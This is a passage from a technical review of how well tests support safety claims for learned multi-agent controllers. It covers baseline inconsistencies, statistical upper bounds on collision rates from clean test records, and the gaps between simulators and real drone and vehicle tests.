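A baseline can also change between papers. Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian, labelled by the multiplier's starting value, 1 or 5. The paper on HMM uses the same labels but describes 1 and 5 as the multiplier's learning rates. In the DGPPO experiments, a learning rate of 0.1 was enough to make training unstable. Either the later description is wrong or the two papers tested different algorithms under the same name.

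Even with identical settings, a method can look safe in one test and unsafe in another. DGPPO kept nearly all agents safe in its developers' experiments, which trained a policy for each team size, but its safety rate fell sharply in HMM's tests of transfer to a more crowded space. Both results can be correct, because the developers' experiments tested policies in familiar conditions.

The comparison of traffic filters by Xu and colleagues is better controlled. All the filters received actions from the same policies and used the same solver and emergency fallback. The researchers tuned each filter by choosing, from the settings nearly as safe as the safest, the one that let the most vehicles reach their goals. They also changed one part of their own filter at a time, which let them trace the collisions to the one-step condition. This kind of comparison supports a conclusion about why a filter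 works, though the collision rates apply only to this simulator.

### What a clean record supports

A controller that has never collided in a test may still have a collision rate above zero. If its true rate is p per run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the runs are independent. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n it is close to 3/n, so 1,800 clean episodes give a bound of about 0.17%. The same reasoning, extended to distances and to tests with one failure, gives:

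| Test | Record | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Filter distillation, local sensing | 0 in 1,800 episodes | 0.17% per episode |
| Only episodes with several agents | 0 in 1,200 episodes | 0.25% per episode |
| Only double integrators with 3 agents and 4 obstacles | 0 in 300 episodes | 1.0% per episode |
| Backup-Horizon filter in recorded traffic | 0 in 115 km | 1 per 38 km |
| Layered safety with eight drones | 0 in 25 runs | 11% per run |
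| Filter distillation, all flights | 1 in 18 flights | 24% per flight |
| Only flights with local sensing | 1 in 10 flights | 39% per flight |

These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval, which also has a lower limit, would extend to 27% for one failure in 18 flights.

Gadipudi and colleagues describe all 1,800 episodes in their abstract as multi-agent, but 600 had a single agent, which could hit only obstacles. The other 1,200 tested twelve trained policies in 100 episodes each. New obstacles make the episodes reasonably independent for a given policy, but all 100 share any flaw in its training. If one training run in five produced a dangerous policy, twelve runs would still all turn out well about 7% of the time. The bound of 0.25% therefore applies to the average of these twelve policies, and an engineer who trains a new one faces more uncertainty.

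The 115 km in the traffic test by Xu and colleagues consist of 1,264 recorded drives of about 91 m each, spread over 112 separate periods. Vehicles in the same period share the road, so their kilometres aren't independent. None of the 112 periods had a collision, which gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the chance of a collision in a period with about eleven vehicles. The test replayed the same traffic for ten policies. Counting every replay separately would raise the distance to about 1,150 km and lower the bound to one collision per 380 km, but the replays provide less information than new traffic would, because all ten policies met the same vehicles at the same entry times.

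This test alone is moderate evidence that the filter was necessary. In an earlier stage, policies trained with the filter had 0.04 collisions per kilometre when it was switched off. At that rate, 115 km would produce two to five collisions on average, depending on how many were counted twice, and there would be no collisions by chance between 1% and 10% of the time. The tests with deliberately unsafe policies are more convincing because all the one-step filters failed and the Backup-Horizon filter did not.

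Such tests are far too small to show that collision rates are low enough for public roads. To support a claim of less than one collision per million kilometres, a controller would have to drive about 3 million km without a collision, which is 26,000 times the recorded distance. Showing that fewer than 1% of drone flights fail would take about 300 consecutive flights without a failure.

### Errors that the simulator leaves out

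A proof can cover cases that no test reaches, but it holds only within its model. In SigmaRL, the vehicles move by the same equations, and in the same 0.1-second steps, that the Backup-Horizon filter uses to predict them. Zero collisions in this simulator therefore confirm the proof and the code, but not that the model is accurate for real vehicles.

Xu and colleagues also require only small clearances, 10 cm between vehicles and 2 cm from the lane boundary. If two vehicles each broadcast a position that is off by 5 cm, the errors could use up the whole clearance between them, and a 2 cm error could do the same at the lane boundary. Late messages, which the proof excludes, would add to these errors. An operator could increase both clearances, but the vehicles would then have less room in narrow lanes. The researchers leave laboratory tests to future work and cite earlier findings that learned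 policies perform worse on real vehicles than in simulation.

Other developers leave out similar errors. Zhang and colleagues do not consider random disturbances in DGPPO, and Def-MARL does not consider them either. CBF-RL was tested with random disturbances, which lowered its success rate without the filter by only one percentage point. But that test used a single robot, so it doesn't show how two agents would cope if each misjudged the other's position.

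Flights add some of these errors back. In the distillation experiments, the policies had never trained on real flight, and the drones followed their commanded positions to within 2.4 cm for 95% of the time. But several features made the task easier than it would be outdoors:

- The motion-capture system updated every position 100 times a second.
- The policy received the commanded velocities instead of measured ones.
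- The arena was a copy of the simulated one at 37.5% of its size, and the motion ran at half speed. A drone could fly at no more than 0.375 m/s along each axis.

Even so, position data that arrived one control step (0.1 seconds) late could have turned the closest successful pass into a collision. In that pass, the centres of two drones were 0.18 m apart, 5 cm more than the 0.13 m at which their propellers touch. Two drones flying straight towards each other at 0.375 m/s each close 7.5 cm in one step.

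The flights also used a more lenient definition of a collision than the simulator. Gadipudi and colleagues gave the policy an obstacle radius of 0.30 m, although the real stack of buckets had a radius of 0.16 m. In four of the 18 flights, a drone entered the larger zone, which would have counted as a collision in the simulator, but no propeller came within 3 cm of a bucket. At least 22% of the flights failed by the simulator's rule, and 6% failed by actual contact. The extra radius absorbed errors in flight, as intended, but it means that the collision rates from the simulator and the flights aren't directly comparable.

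### From laboratory flights to daily service

Most other physical tests of the learned multi-agent methods, including those of layered safety and GCBF+, also used small drones. These tests show that the policies can run on real machines and cooperate in a small space, but the tests are too short to measure rare failures. For example, the nine successful flights with seven drones under Def-MARL are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

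The Robotarium is closer to everyday use because visiting researchers, rather than its operators, write the commands it runs. But its barrier filter is handwritten, so its safety record is evidence for handwritten filters rather than learned ones, even when a researcher's controller is learned.

The same distinction applies to commercial warehouses, drone fleets and road vehicles. A company's operating record could cover far more hours than any laboratory test, but a low collision rate is evidence for learned safety methods only if a learned component prevented the collisions. If a central planner reserves a path for each robot and the learned policy only adjusts its speed, the planner deserves most of the credit. A useful record would include how often the conventional safety system intervened, as well as the distance travelled and the number of collisions. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues,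 the filter still changed 6.1% of the actions of policies that had trained with it. A fleet with such a filter could operate for years without a collision even if its policies regularly proposed actions that the filter had to correct.
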